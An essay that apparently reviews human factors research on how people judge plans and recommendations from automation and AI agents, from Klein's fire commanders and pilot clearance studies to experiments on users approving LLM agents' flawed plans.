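Endsley and Kiris's result suggests that even a reviewer who opens the file may miss the problem. Someone who has let the agent do the reconciliation may see rows of figures and recognize them as invoice data without comparing them with an instruction given an hour earlier. To tell that reviewer apart from one who never looked, a company would need to record whether people opened the file before approving the transfer, and then ask them what was in it.

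## How does judging a plan differ from watching a running process?

Approving a plan takes more imagination than answering a permission prompt, because the plan describes a series of actions that haven't happened yet. In the classic complacency experiments, by contrast, participants watched a system that was already running.

### Noticing a fault

In the simplest kind of fault detection, a person knows what normal operation looks like, watches a steady stream of readings, and must notice an abnormal reading before the fault does harm. The engine gauges in the 1993 flight simulation worked this way. Participants didn't need to understand engines to do well, because an abnormal reading was enough to show that something was wrong.

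The time limit can be set as a distance. Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, describes a US Navy cruiser that two Iranian fighters approached with their fire-control radars on. The commander decided that the pilots were only harassing him, but he still told his crew to watch for signs of a missile launch, such as a sudden turn away. He also set a minimum distance, and would be ready to engage the fighters if they came closer.

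Most real processes are harder to read than a gauge. In a nuclear plant, Klein notes, symptoms may appear some time after their cause, and the operators' own corrections can produce new ones. He also describes a simulated flight in which an engine lost oil pressure. The flight engineer reduced power, which cut the flow of fuel that helps cool the engine. The engine's temperature rose, and the engineer took this as a second sign of failure and shut the engine down. The engineer had noticed both readings promptly, so looking more often would not have helped. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes noticing from interpreting in a framework for studying human error, which treats "detecting and noticing", understanding, and decision making as separate functions, each with its own causes of failure.

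### Imagining what a plan will do

A person judging a plan has to work out what would happen if someone carried it out, with no abnormal reading to notice. One of the best-known accounts of how people do this comes from the psychologist Gary Klein, who studied fire commanders in the 1980s. He and his colleagues examined 156 decisions from more than 30 incidents, and found that the commanders had made over 80% of them in less than a minute. Klein (1997) recalls in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* that the commanders said they had not been comparing options at all, although the researchers had expected them to compare a few before choosing one.

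Klein explains this with the recognition-primed decision model. An experienced commander recognizes a fire as a familiar type, and so knows which goals are realistic, which signs matter, what should happen next and how people usually respond. If there is time, the commander then tests the usual response by mental simulation, imagining it step by step to see where it would lead. If it seems to work, the commander goes ahead. If it has a flaw, the commander tries to repair it, and moves on to the next most typical response only if the repair fails.

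In a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), Klein describes managers at a forest fire who planned to use a certain road to move crews to and from the fire line. One of them realized that a slight shift in the wind could quickly bring the fire across the road, so they closed it and used a less convenient one. They rejected the first road because they imagined using it and saw how it could go wrong, not because they compared it with the second.

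The evidence for the model comes mostly from asking people about past decisions, and Klein concedes he can't prove that the commanders weren't comparing options unconsciously. The model also depends on experience. Experienced city fire commanders made 80% of their decisions this way, compared with only 42% for cadets in their first days of training to lead tank platoons.

A person builds a mental simulation by starting from the present situation and imagining how each action would change it. In a 1995 chapter, Klein and Beth Crandall wrote that people run simulations forward to test a course of action, and backward from the present to work out how a problem arose. So people who watch a running process use mental simulation too, but usually after they have noticed something odd. The cruiser's commander, for instance, tried and failed to imagine why a pilot planning an attack would behave so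 conspicuously.

Simulation is most useful for finding harm that a plan would do to something outside it. An officer on the same cruiser considered firing chaff, which distracts incoming missiles. He then pictured where the ships were and saw that his own lay between the fighters and the flagship it was defending, so a missile diverted by the chaff might hit the flagship. Firing chaff is a standard defence, and he could not have found the problem in a description of the procedure.

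### Reviewing someone else's plan

Klein's commanders were mostly testing their own ideas, whereas a person who reviews an agent's plan is testing one they didn't come up with. Klein thought this mattered because people who recognize a situation usually know from experience the strengths and weaknesses of the typical response. People who get the response from a colleague or a decision support system probably lack that background, and it can be risky to go ahead without it.

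Reviewers may also not simulate the plan at all. Klein reports that officers on such cruisers most often evaluated an option by checking whether it had the necessary properties. A programmer can do the same with an agent's plan, approving it because it includes a backup and tests and looks like every other database change. Klein (2008), in an article also called *Naturalistic Decision Making*, describes recognition as the intuitive part of his model and simulation as the deliberate part. He thought relying on recognition alone was too risky, because the first idea that comes to mind is sometimes flawed. A reviewer who approves a plan because it looks familiar skips the simulation that could reveal its flaws.

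Looking for a workable plan is also different from looking for the worst thing a plan could do. Klein's chapter warns that recognition can lead to "tunnel vision and self-deception" when an officer has to anticipate an enemy's most damaging move. Reviewing an agent's plan that could destroy customer data is more like anticipating that move than choosing how to fight a fire, even though the agent is not an enemy.

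### How much people can imagine

The simulations Klein collected were fairly simple. He estimates, in a passage reproduced on Bookmate, that people can manage at most three moving parts and about six steps. In *Sources of Power*, he attributes this to limited working memory. People can get round the limit by drawing a diagram or treating several steps as one. For example, an experienced programmer might treat "move the column" as a single step, which leaves room to think about everything else but could also hide a mistake in the order of the smaller steps.

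Klein's numbers are a rule of thumb from case studies, and later experiments suggest they may be too high. *The capacity limits of mental simulation* (2024) concludes that people can probably move only one object at a time in their imagination. Strong cues that the objects belonged together reduced the difficulty but didn't remove it, and motivation made no difference. If the same is true of plans, telling reviewers to try harder won't help them much with complicated ones. But the experiments were about moving objects, and a programmer with a written plan doesn't have to hold every step in mind.

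*Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021) reports two errors that would be serious in a plan review. People predicting physical events often got their order backwards, and they rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone, which can't be true. Someone who made the second mistake with a plan would be too confident that the whole plan would work. If each of six steps has an independent 95% chance of going well, the chance that all six do is 74%.

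People cope with these limits by simplifying. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette et al., 2026) builds on growing evidence that people simulate a reduced version of a situation and leave out details that don't matter. A reviewer who simplifies a plan this way risks leaving out an important detail.

Even when people notice a sign of trouble, they may explain it away. Klein observes that once people have built a mental simulation, they tend to "fall in love with it". They find a reason to dismiss the first piece of contrary evidence, then the second, and lose track of how much they have dismissed. Explaining evidence away isn't always a mistake, since some odd facts are unimportant. The psychologist Marvin Cohen argued that people should dismiss contrary evidence up to a point, but give up the explanation when the exceptions accumulate.

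Operators of running processes also explain away odd readings, but a fault in a running process may keep producing evidence until the operator can no longer ignore it. A reviewer who explains away a problem in a plan may see no more evidence until the agent has carried out the plan.

### The same flaw on paper and in operation

Suppose an agent proposes to reorganize a web shop's customer records. It plans to copy the delivery addresses from an old database column into a new one, change the shop's code to use the new column, run the tests, and delete the old column. But at 2 a.m. every night, a separate program reads the old column and prints shipping labels for the warehouse, which starts packing at 6 a.m. Another team keeps that program's code elsewhere, and the agent has never seen it.

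Each step of the plan looks sensible, and the copying comes before the deletion. To see the flaw, the reviewer has to know that the nightly job exists, that it reads the old column, and that nobody will update it before 2 a.m. With those facts, the simulation is easy. It has three moving parts (the two columns and the job) and six steps: the agent copies the addresses, switches the code, runs the tests and deletes the old column, and then the job starts and fails to find its data. That is just within Klein's estimate, so a reviewer who misses the flaw more likely lacked a fact than ran out of working memory. Experience can partly make up for the missing fact, because someone who has deleted columns before may think to ask what else reads this one.

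A second flaw is harder to imagine, although the plan contains all the information needed to find it. If the shop stays open during the change, a customer may enter a new address after the agent has copied the old ones but before it has switched the code. The new address goes into the old column, which the agent then deletes. To find this flaw, the reviewer has to keep track of the customers' edits as well as the two columns and the job.

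Suppose the reviewer approves the plan and the agent deletes the old column at 4 p.m. The shop works and the tests pass. For the next ten hours, even someone who watched every reading would see nothing wrong with the labels. At 2 a.m. an error appears in the job's log, and the number of labels, usually about 300, is zero. Somebody has four hours to notice before the warehouse opens. A person who checks the count every four hours will notice in time, and one who checks every eight hours, starting at a random moment, has a 50% chance.

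This person can detect the fault without knowing anything about columns, as long as they know that 300 labels is normal and zero is not. Repairing it would require reasoning backward to the deletion. To detect the fault, though, they have to be watching the labels, because someone watching the agent would have seen it report success at 4 p.m. and stop.

| | Watching a running process | Judging a plan |
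|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A reading departs from normal | The agent presents a plan and waits |
| Pace | The process sets it | The reviewer mostly sets it |
| Reference standard | How the process normally behaves | What the reviewer wants, and knows about how the system works |
| Evidence available | New readings, including the effects of a fault | The text of the plan and whatever the reviewer looks up |
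| Typical error | Missing a fault or noticing it late | Failing to foresee an effect |
| Cost of stopping | Interrupted and perhaps half-finished work | A delay while someone checks or revises the plan |

In the example, asking the other team about the column would take the reviewer a few minutes. Stopping the agent halfway could leave some of the code using the old column and some using the new one. After the deletion, the missing labels are fairly easy to fix, because someone can rebuild the old column from the new one and run the job again. But the customer's changed address is gone unless there is a recent backup. Careful monitoring can therefore make up for a poor plan review when the harm is visible and reversible, but not when the only copy of something has been deleted.

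Judging a plan and watching it run are sometimes linked. A pilot who enters a new flight path has to predict what the autopilot will do, which pilots often find difficult, and then watch whether it does that. Likewise, a programmer who has read an agent's plan closely will know better what to watch for during the run.

### Can someone be complacent about a plan?

Parasuraman and Manzey defined complacency for monitoring, so the term may not apply to a reviewer who carelessly reads a plan that the agent hasn't started. Lee Roy Beach, in a chapter of *Decision Making in Action*, similarly separates deciding how to pursue a goal from deciding, once the work has begun, whether it is making adequate progress.

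But both tasks can fail because the person gathered too little information. The night operator may look at the label count too rarely. The reviewer may never search the company's code for the old column's name, although the search would take only a minute and would reveal the nightly job. If complacency matters because people who rely on a machine stop checking, it seems arbitrary to apply the word to the operator but not to the reviewer.

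Klein found some failures of this kind in a review of about 450 decisions by firefighters, airline pilots and intensive care nurses, who acknowledged 25 mistakes. In several, the person had not obtained information they needed, because of inexperience or a heavy workload. Klein traced 21 of the 25 mistakes to inexperience. One new fire commander, for example, didn't realize that a building's type of construction made it likely to become unstable in even a small fire. The sample includes only mistakes that people recognized and admitted, so it can't show how common each cause is. But people can evidently gather too little information because they don't know what to look for, even with no automation to make them careless.

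Suppose three reviewers all approve the plan to delete the column. The first doesn't search for other programs that use it. The second searches the shop's code and finds nothing, because the nightly job is stored elsewhere. The third finds the job but decides it must be an old program that nobody runs any more. Only the first clearly checked too little. The second made a reasonable effort but searched in the wrong place, and the third found the crucial fact but misinterpreted it.

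The first reviewer may not be complacent either. If she didn't know that other programs could read the column, she needed to learn more about databases. She could be called complacent if she knew she should search for those programs but didn't, because the agent's last twenty plans had been fine or because she was busy with something else. Even then, "automation bias" fits better, because she relied on the agent's recommendation instead of searching. Researchers who study decision aids have measured how much information people check before they accept advice, so they can test this explanation without treating a plan as a running process.

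A reviewer can also consider too few possible outcomes. *The Role of Mental Simulation in Judgments of Likelihood* (Dougherty, Gettys and Thomas, 1997) found that people's estimates of how likely a chain of events is depend partly on whether they have imagined one chain or several. A programmer who pictures only the plan succeeding may therefore misjudge its chances. Imagining other outcomes helps mainly by suggesting which facts to look up, such as whether anything runs overnight.

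How often someone looks is central to the definition of complacency, but it is also a poor measure of plan review. An operator who checks the label count again may learn something new, because the count may have changed. A reviewer who rereads the plan sees the same words and has to consult another source to learn about the nightly job, so what matters is which sources they consult.

That makes it harder to say how much checking is enough. Bagheri and Jamieson could calculate an ideal schedule for checking three displays because they knew what the displays were. Nobody can list everything that might be relevant to a plan, and a reviewer who has never heard of the nightly job can't decide whether it's worth checking. A more practical standard would be what competent colleagues do. If nine out of ten experienced database engineers would ask what else reads a column before deleting it, a reviewer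 who knows to ask and doesn't has checked too little, even if nothing else was using the column.

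## What did earlier research find about people approving machine proposals?

Aviation researchers were studying approval, as well as monitoring, more than thirty years ago. The US Federal Aviation Administration was planning to send clearances (air traffic control's instructions about route, altitude and speed) to aircraft as digital messages. The flight computer could load a new route by itself, and the pilot would only have to authorize it. NASA researchers who tried this in flight in 1990 thought it saved a lot of work. Others worried that pilots who only pressed a button might not think through what they were agreeing to.

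### Clearances that pilots should have refused

Hahn and Hansman (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, tested whether nine airline pilots in a cockpit simulator would catch wrong clearances. Each descent included five clearances, two of which were wrong. One sent the aircraft into a thunderstorm, and the other contained a routing error, such as telling the crew to expect a runway that didn't exist at their destination. The pilots caught 96% of the 83 clearances into storms, but only 55% of the 52 routing errors.

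Clearances into storms were easier to catch partly because the weather radar and the aircraft's route appeared on the same display. When the computer also drew the proposed route on that display, pilots rejected every clearance into a storm immediately. When clearances came as text or by voice, pilots immediately rejected only about half of those into storms, but they caught nearly all the rest before the procedure was over.

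Routing errors are harder to recognize because controllers often have reasons that pilots can't see, so Hahn and Hansman left 28 other odd routings out of the count. Pilots in busy airspace often receive instructions that look illogical, and one said that crews flying into New York "expect anything". A programmer who sees a strange step in an agent's plan has a similar problem, because the step may be a mistake or a sensible response to something the agent found in the code.

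Pilots caught 64% of the routing errors when the computer loaded the clearance for them, and 42% when they had to type it in themselves. There were too few errors to confirm the difference, and the simulator's keyboard was unlike the one in their aircraft. But the result doesn't support the idea that people judge a proposal better if they have to enter it by hand. Hahn and Hansman suggest that typing took up attention the pilots could have spent checking whether the route made sense.

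Olson and Sarter's *Management by consent in human-machine systems* reports a larger experiment. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents in a simulator and responded to a series of clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict, and the pilots could refuse the clearance or intervene. They often failed to notice the conflict and let the machine go ahead, especially when short of time.

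There were two kinds of conflict, which the same researchers had described in an earlier paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999). In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break a rule or be impossible to follow, like an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is acceptable, but the automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or carries it out in an undesirable way.

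Pilots were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they expected. For example, a pilot might agree to a change of runway without realizing that the computer will also drop an altitude limit entered earlier. Someone can confirm that the machine will do what they asked and still miss the extra action. A programmer could easily make the same mistake when approving a plan to update one software package if the installer also updates ten others.

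A person can catch an unwanted action either by predicting what the machine should do and noticing that it is about to do something else, or because the display makes the action obvious even to someone who wasn't expecting it. Olson and Sarter concluded from the pilots' performance and comments that both had failed, because the pilots found it hard to predict the automation's behaviour and the automation gave poor feedback about what it was going to do. A pilot who can't work out what a flight computer will do may miss the conflict however often they look at the display, so this isn't complacency as Parasuraman and Manzey define it.

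In a dissertation on closely related research, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that pilots detected conflicts less well if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation. The first finding fits the idea that people check a proposal less when they trust its source, but the second is the opposite of what we would expect from complacency. One possible explanation is that pilots who understood the automation poorly both distrusted it and had trouble predicting it.

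Many pilots have this trouble outside the simulator. In *Automation management strategies*, 78.2% of the airline pilots surveyed said that automation had surprised them at some point. Pilots hoped to keep control through management by consent, but it gives them much less control when they can't tell what they are agreeing to.

Olson and Sarter's evidence doesn't fully rule out carelessness. Pilots' accounts of their own thinking can reveal confusion, but they are less likely to reveal a check the pilots never thought to make. The effect of time pressure also has more than one possible explanation, because a hurried pilot has less time both to look at the display and to predict what the computer will do.

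### Routes suggested by a computer

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied something closer to an agent's plan than a clearance, which is usually a short instruction. They gave 30 airline pilots four flights that had run into bad weather and asked what each aircraft should do.

Ten pilots drew their own routes on a map, while the computer worked out the fuel, arrival times and best altitudes. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and have the computer find the shortest route within them. For the last ten, the computer suggested a route as soon as the problem appeared, and they could still use the other tools to look for a better one.

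On the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer suggested a poor route. It treated the weather forecast as certain, so it proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have grown together. A route further west was safer. On the first flight, the computer's route was reasonable, though it passed closer to a storm than some pilots liked.

| Number of pilots out of ten who | Drew their own routes | Could ask for a route | Received a suggestion automatically |
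|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the computer's reasonable route (first flight) | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Worked out more than one route in detail (first flight) | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Chose the poor eastern route (third flight) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Worked out more than one type of route in detail (third flight) | 5 | 3 | 9 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, says that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The difference was four pilots instead of one, with ten pilots in each group. If the designs made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 30% of the time. The evidence that suggestions changed how pilots worked is much stronger than the evidence that they led to more bad choices.

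Nine of the ten pilots who received the poor suggestion worked out an alternative, so they did not accept it blindly. Several looked at the western route, saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, and rejected it for that reason alone. They had no other alternative in mind, so they went back to the computer's eastern route. They had checked the western route for faults but showed no sign of asking what would happen on the eastern route if the forecast was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

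A reviewer can therefore work hard on a decision and still accept the machine's bad plan. These pilots would look like the most careful group in the experiment if judged by how many alternatives they considered. A programmer who asks an agent for a second plan, finds a flaw in it and goes back to the first may likewise look careful while accepting a bad plan.

On the first flight, the suggestions affected what pilots looked at. Pilots who drew their own routes had to choose each leg, so they zoomed in on the point where the aircraft could turn south past the storm. They could then see how close the shorter route came to the forecast storm, and most stayed further north. Of the 20 pilots who were given a suggested route, 18 viewed the finished route on a map of the whole country and thought it looked fine. An agent's plan also arrives finished, and its reviewer may never look closely at the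 decisions that produced it.

Layton and colleagues called "overreliance" a shallow label for this because it doesn't explain how the computer's design changed the pilots' thinking. Dekker and Hollnagel criticized "complacency" on similar grounds ten years later. The criticism is fair here, since "overreliance" would cover both a pilot who never considered another route and one who rejected a good route for a bad reason.

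Pilots who drew their own routes sometimes made mistakes too. The only one of them who chose the eastern route picked each leg separately and never compared the whole route with a western one. Another flew around the storms entirely and used 24% more fuel than the sensible route needed. On the second flight, four of the ten who drew their own routes went south into a headwind, which took about eight minutes longer, while all ten who received a suggestion took the faster northern route. Suggestions helped when they were good, so a high acceptance rate would have been the right result on that flight.

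A later study with almost the same title, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. It examined when a computer's suggestions improve people's planning and when they make it worse.

### Counting the checks people make

None of these experiments directly measured how much of the necessary checking people did before they agreed to a proposal. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) did. They had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. For each diagnosis, the researchers worked out which readings a person would need in order to verify it, and recorded which ones each participant looked at. Their measure was in effect

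share of necessary checks made = necessary readings checked ÷ all necessary readings.

If a diagnosis depended on six readings and the participant looked at three before accepting it, the share of readings checked was 50%. Any share below 100% counted as some degree of complacency. This measure avoids inferring complacency from acceptance alone.

The participants generally checked too little. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it tended to be the ones who had checked least. Complacency made this error more likely but not inevitable, since some people who skipped checks did not make it.

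Half of the participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could fail. Afterwards, those who had seen it fail checked more of the necessary readings, but still not all of them.

People seem to learn quite specific lessons from failures. In a similar experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, the failures during training were missed alarms. People who had experienced them became better at noticing faults that set off no alarm, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more carefully and were just as likely to follow a wrong one. Someone whose agent crashes halfway through a job may therefore learn to watch for crashes without becoming any more careful about the agent's plans.

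In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. A failure affected people more than a period of trouble-free work did. If this applies to AI agents, one memorable mistake could undo the effect of many good runs, provided the user notices it.

The share of necessary checks that a reviewer makes is a better measure than the approval rate, but it treats every check as equally important. For example, a reviewer of the plan to delete the old address column could have confirmed that there was a backup, read the tests, checked the copied addresses and looked at the order of the steps, but not asked what else read the column. That reviewer would have scored 80% for making four of the five checks, but missed the one that would have shown that the nightly label job still needed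 the column.

The share of checks made also can't reveal every kind of careless acceptance. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, concluded from two experiments that people follow wrong advice in three ways. They may skip some of the checks, find evidence against the advice but discount it, or look at that evidence without taking it in. Only the first would lower the share of checks made. The third resembles what happened in the flight simulation, when some people missed engine failures on gauges directly under their eyes.

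### Accepting an agent's route changes

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, studied complacency with a convoy task like the one in the eye-tracking experiment described earlier. Some of the agent's proposed route changes were wrong, and participants had to decide which to accept. They had independent information about only the current route in the first experiment, and about both the current and proposed routes in the second. Within each experiment, the researchers varied how much of its reasoning the agent showed.

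In the first experiment, people who saw the agent's reasoning accepted fewer wrong proposals. But when the agent added information that made the situation ambiguous, people accepted more wrong proposals again, and their trust matched the agent's reliability less well. In the second experiment, seeing the reasoning had little effect, and differences between people seemed to matter more.

An explanation probably helps most when a reviewer has little else to judge the proposal by. Once people could compare the two routes themselves, they needed the agent's explanation less. Hossain and colleagues found that people approved fewer unsafe requests when the screen showed more information, but the harm from ambiguous information shows that this benefit depends on what is added. The extra facts in their study bore directly on whether a request broke the user's rules. Facts that leave the answer uncertain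 may encourage a tired reviewer to agree with the agent.

Wright and colleagues measured complacent behaviour mainly by how often people accepted bad proposals. They also recorded decision times and how often people rejected good proposals, to tell whether people had become better at judging proposals or just more likely to reject them. But people can also accept a bad proposal because of a misunderstanding, so the results are better evidence about what makes people accept bad proposals than about complacency.

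### Wrong advice and missing advice

If complacency and automation bias are the same thing, wrong advice from a machine should do about as much harm as no advice. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared these two failures. Two groups diagnosed faults in a simulated process with an aid that was right on several trials in a row. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group a wrong diagnosis and the other group none. A third group worked without an aid throughout.

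When the aid stopped giving advice, people took longer to reach a diagnosis and were somewhat less accurate. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Wickens and colleagues attributed the effect of wrong advice to automation bias and the effect of missing advice to complacency, and concluded that automation bias was the more serious problem.

The difference may have a simpler cause. People who receive no diagnosis know they have to find one, whereas people who receive a wrong diagnosis already have an answer and may see no reason to look further. Both groups could have become equally inattentive during the earlier trials, and the missing diagnosis could have prompted the group without one to start paying attention again. So the experiment is good evidence that wrong advice is more dangerous than missing advice, but weaker evidence that complacency and automation bias are separate processes.

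For AI agents, the result suggests that a user is safer when an agent stops and reports that it has no plan than when it confidently presents a bad one. A plan that leaves out an important step counts as wrong advice, because it looks complete and doesn't prompt the user to work out what is missing.

### Does the integrated model cover plan approval?

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* proposes a single model to explain both phenomena. In this model, characteristics of the person, the situation and the automation together affect how much attention the person gives to information that could reveal a mistake. These characteristics include attitudes to technology, competing tasks and how consistently the machine performs. A person whose attention is reduced may look at too little of that information, or look at it without thinking about it. As a result,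 they understand the situation less well.

Inattention does no visible harm while the machine is right, and each uneventful occasion encourages the person to rely on the machine a little more. When the machine is wrong, inattention can lead to an error of omission or commission. A person who notices the error will probably pay more attention for a while.

The model extends beyond monitoring. It covers an operator who accepts a diagnosis after looking at three of the six readings needed to verify it, and Bahner, Hüper and Manzey called that behaviour complacency. An agent's plan is also a recommendation that a person can check before accepting. The model fits well the reviewer who knew to search for other programs that used the old column but relied on the agent's record instead. It also fits a reviewer who opens the list of programs but doesn't take in the name of the nightly job.

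But a diagnosis concerns something that has already happened, and participants in the process-control experiments could verify it from readings on the screen. No reading directly shows what a plan will do, so a reviewer has to predict it. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment had trouble because they couldn't predict how the flight computer would carry out a clearance. A reviewer can make every reasonable check and still fail to foresee the effect of a step, which is different from the lack of attention that the model describes.

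The pilots who chose the poor eastern route are harder to classify. They didn't consider that the forecast might be wrong, which could count as inattention to relevant information. But nine of the ten who received the suggestion explored alternatives, and those who rejected the western route because of its turbulence were attending to a real concern. They compared the routes badly. If the model covered every important consideration a person overlooked, it would explain almost any bad decision made with a computer's help, and Dekker and Hollnagel's objection to complacency would apply to it too.

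The link between attention and competing work is also less certain for plans. Parasuraman and Manzey tied complacency to competing tasks, but did not do the same for automation bias, which they found in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. The reduction that Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found after exposure to failures was only partial, which is consistent with this conclusion. A programmer who gives a plan their full attention for ten minutes could therefore still accept it too readily.

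So the model's broader concept covers plan approval only when a reviewer skips a check they knew how to make, or barely takes in what it shows. "Automation bias" is still the more exact name for accepting the plan in those cases. "Complacency" can describe the insufficient checking, if someone has measured it. Neither term fits a reviewer who couldn't predict what the plan would do, or who compared two plans and chose badly.

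An experiment could separate these cases by asking experienced programmers to review a plan with a planted flaw. Beforehand, other engineers would list the checks they considered necessary. The researchers would record which files the reviewers opened and which searches they ran, and ask each reviewer what would happen after the final step. If those who approved the plan had made far fewer of the listed checks than those who refused it, the integrated model would explain the result well. If both groups had made the same checks but only those who refused could describe the damage, the problem would be that the others had failed to predict the plan's effects.

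## How well do people judge the plans of AI agents?

People can trust an agent's flawed plans as readily as its correct ones. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people recruited online used an AI agent for six everyday jobs, such as exchanging currency, booking a TV repair and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a numbered plan for each job, then turned each main step into one action. It ran on GPT-3.5, a now very old OpenAI model, and worked in a simulation, so no real money moved.

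Three of the plans contained a flaw and three were correct. About half of the participants could edit the plans before the agent started. About half could correct the agent's actions as it worked, and these halves overlapped, which made four groups of roughly 60 people. Everyone earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result. For every plan, He and colleagues asked whether people trusted it to produce a correct outcome. The 63 people who could change neither the plans nor the actions answered as follows:

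| Job | Flaw in the plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs in which the agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Two transactions in one main step | 89% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | No step to look up the full card number | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | An unnecessary last step | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | None | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | None | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 81% | 6% |

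Across both groups that could not edit plans, people trusted flawed and correct plans equally often, 87% of the time on average. Their sensitivity, in the terms of signal detection theory, was therefore zero. He and colleagues counted a judgement as right if the person trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. The average score was 50%, the same score someone would get by trusting all six plans without reading them.

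The scoring is a little unfair, because whether a plan is flawed depends partly on the agent that carries it out. The credit card plan worked in 78% of runs, so it was reasonable to trust it. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent usually chose the wrong itinerary, which nobody could have foreseen from the plan. Even judged by results, though, people didn't do much better, since almost as many trusted the plan for the job that always failed as trusted the plan for the alarms. The flawed plans were also all for jobs that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, which should have been a reason to read them more closely.

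### Repairing bad plans and spoiling good ones

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, so most did more than click through. Their edits improved the currency plan, which asked the agent to buy euros and sell dollars in the same main step. The agent carried out only one action per main step, so it bought the euros but didn't sell the dollars. The tutorial had explained this rule, and splitting the step in two would have fixed the plan. About 14 of the 121 got both transactions done correctly, compared with none of the people who couldn't edit plans.

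Editing made most of the other plans worse. On the researchers' five-point quality scale, the three correct plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8, and the plan for the TV repair also got slightly worse. Editing did the most harm in the alarm task, where, among people who could not correct the agent's actions later, the agent succeeded in 95% of runs if they could not edit the plan and 75% if they could.

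Giving people an editor may have suggested that the plans needed editing. They also had to guess what the agent would do with each step, which He and colleagues acknowledge was unclear. Complacency is a poor description of someone who works on a plan and makes it worse. Because edits can make a plan worse, the number of changes a reviewer makes is not a good measure of how well they reviewed it.

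He and colleagues think that people trusted the flawed plans because the plans looked plausible. All six had a clear structure and covered most of what the user had asked for, and one participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement". This explanation is believable, but the experiment didn't test it, since there were no untidy plans for comparison. People who had used language models more tended to trust the agent more, but they were no better at telling good plans from bad ones (correlation 0.05).

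### Plans that contain everything a reviewer needs

People did much better with puzzles that they could check by hand. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed 30 people plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms with two grippers. To check a plan, participants only had to follow the robot's moves and see whether each ball ended up in the right room. Each participant judged two plans from a conventional solver and two from the language model GPT-4o, and earned a bonus for accuracy. The solver's plans were always correct, while half of GPT-4o's were wrong.

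Participants judged 88% of the solver's plans correctly and 76% of the language model's. If they accepted the model's correct plans as often as they accepted the solver's, they must have rejected about 64% of its wrong ones. In the experiment on everyday jobs, people who could not edit plans distrusted only 13% of the flawed ones. The comparison is very rough, but it fits the idea that people find more flaws when the plan itself contains the evidence, such as a ball in the wrong room, than when they need outside knowledge, such as how a bank's software works.

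In another version, participants read an explanation of each plan before deciding, and their accuracy rose to 88%. But the researchers had written the explanations by hand, and each one gave away whether the plan was correct. A typical explanation of a wrong plan named the ball that the robot had failed to move. An agent usually hasn't detected the mistakes in its own plan, so it can't provide this kind of explanation. The improvement is therefore evidence that an accurate check by someone else helps people judge plans. Participants still got 12% of their answers wrong, even though they had just read the right one.

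The last version let participants ask for a revision. They chose one of two lines in the plan, and the language model rewrote everything from that line on, with no guarantee that the new plan would be better. Participants trusted this version more than the plain language model (4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85) but judged fewer plans correctly (69%, compared with 76%). Neither difference was statistically significant, but Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the revision had fixed any problems and so read the new plan less critically. If they are right, this would matter a good deal for coding agents, because people often send plans back. Claude Code users, for example, reject 39% of them, and a developer who has just had one objection answered may feel that the review is done.

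### How developers read plans

Neither experiment involved professionals reviewing plans for their own work. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, interviewed ten people who use coding agents: nine practitioners at large software companies and one student with software engineering experience. Six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them, or passed straight through the review. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Another read at most a page before accepting a plan.

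Five people had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. This sometimes caused problems. One skipped a section of a plan and later found that reading it would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

The interviewees often gave small changes to the agent without a plan, and paid more attention to large features, unfamiliar systems and sensitive components. When they reviewed a plan, they often checked whether the agent had understood their request, not whether its proposal would work. Even a careful reader could have missed some of the problems they described. One agent's plan depended on a network connection that turned out to be impossible, for a reason documented deep in another team's wiki. Another interviewee said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head".

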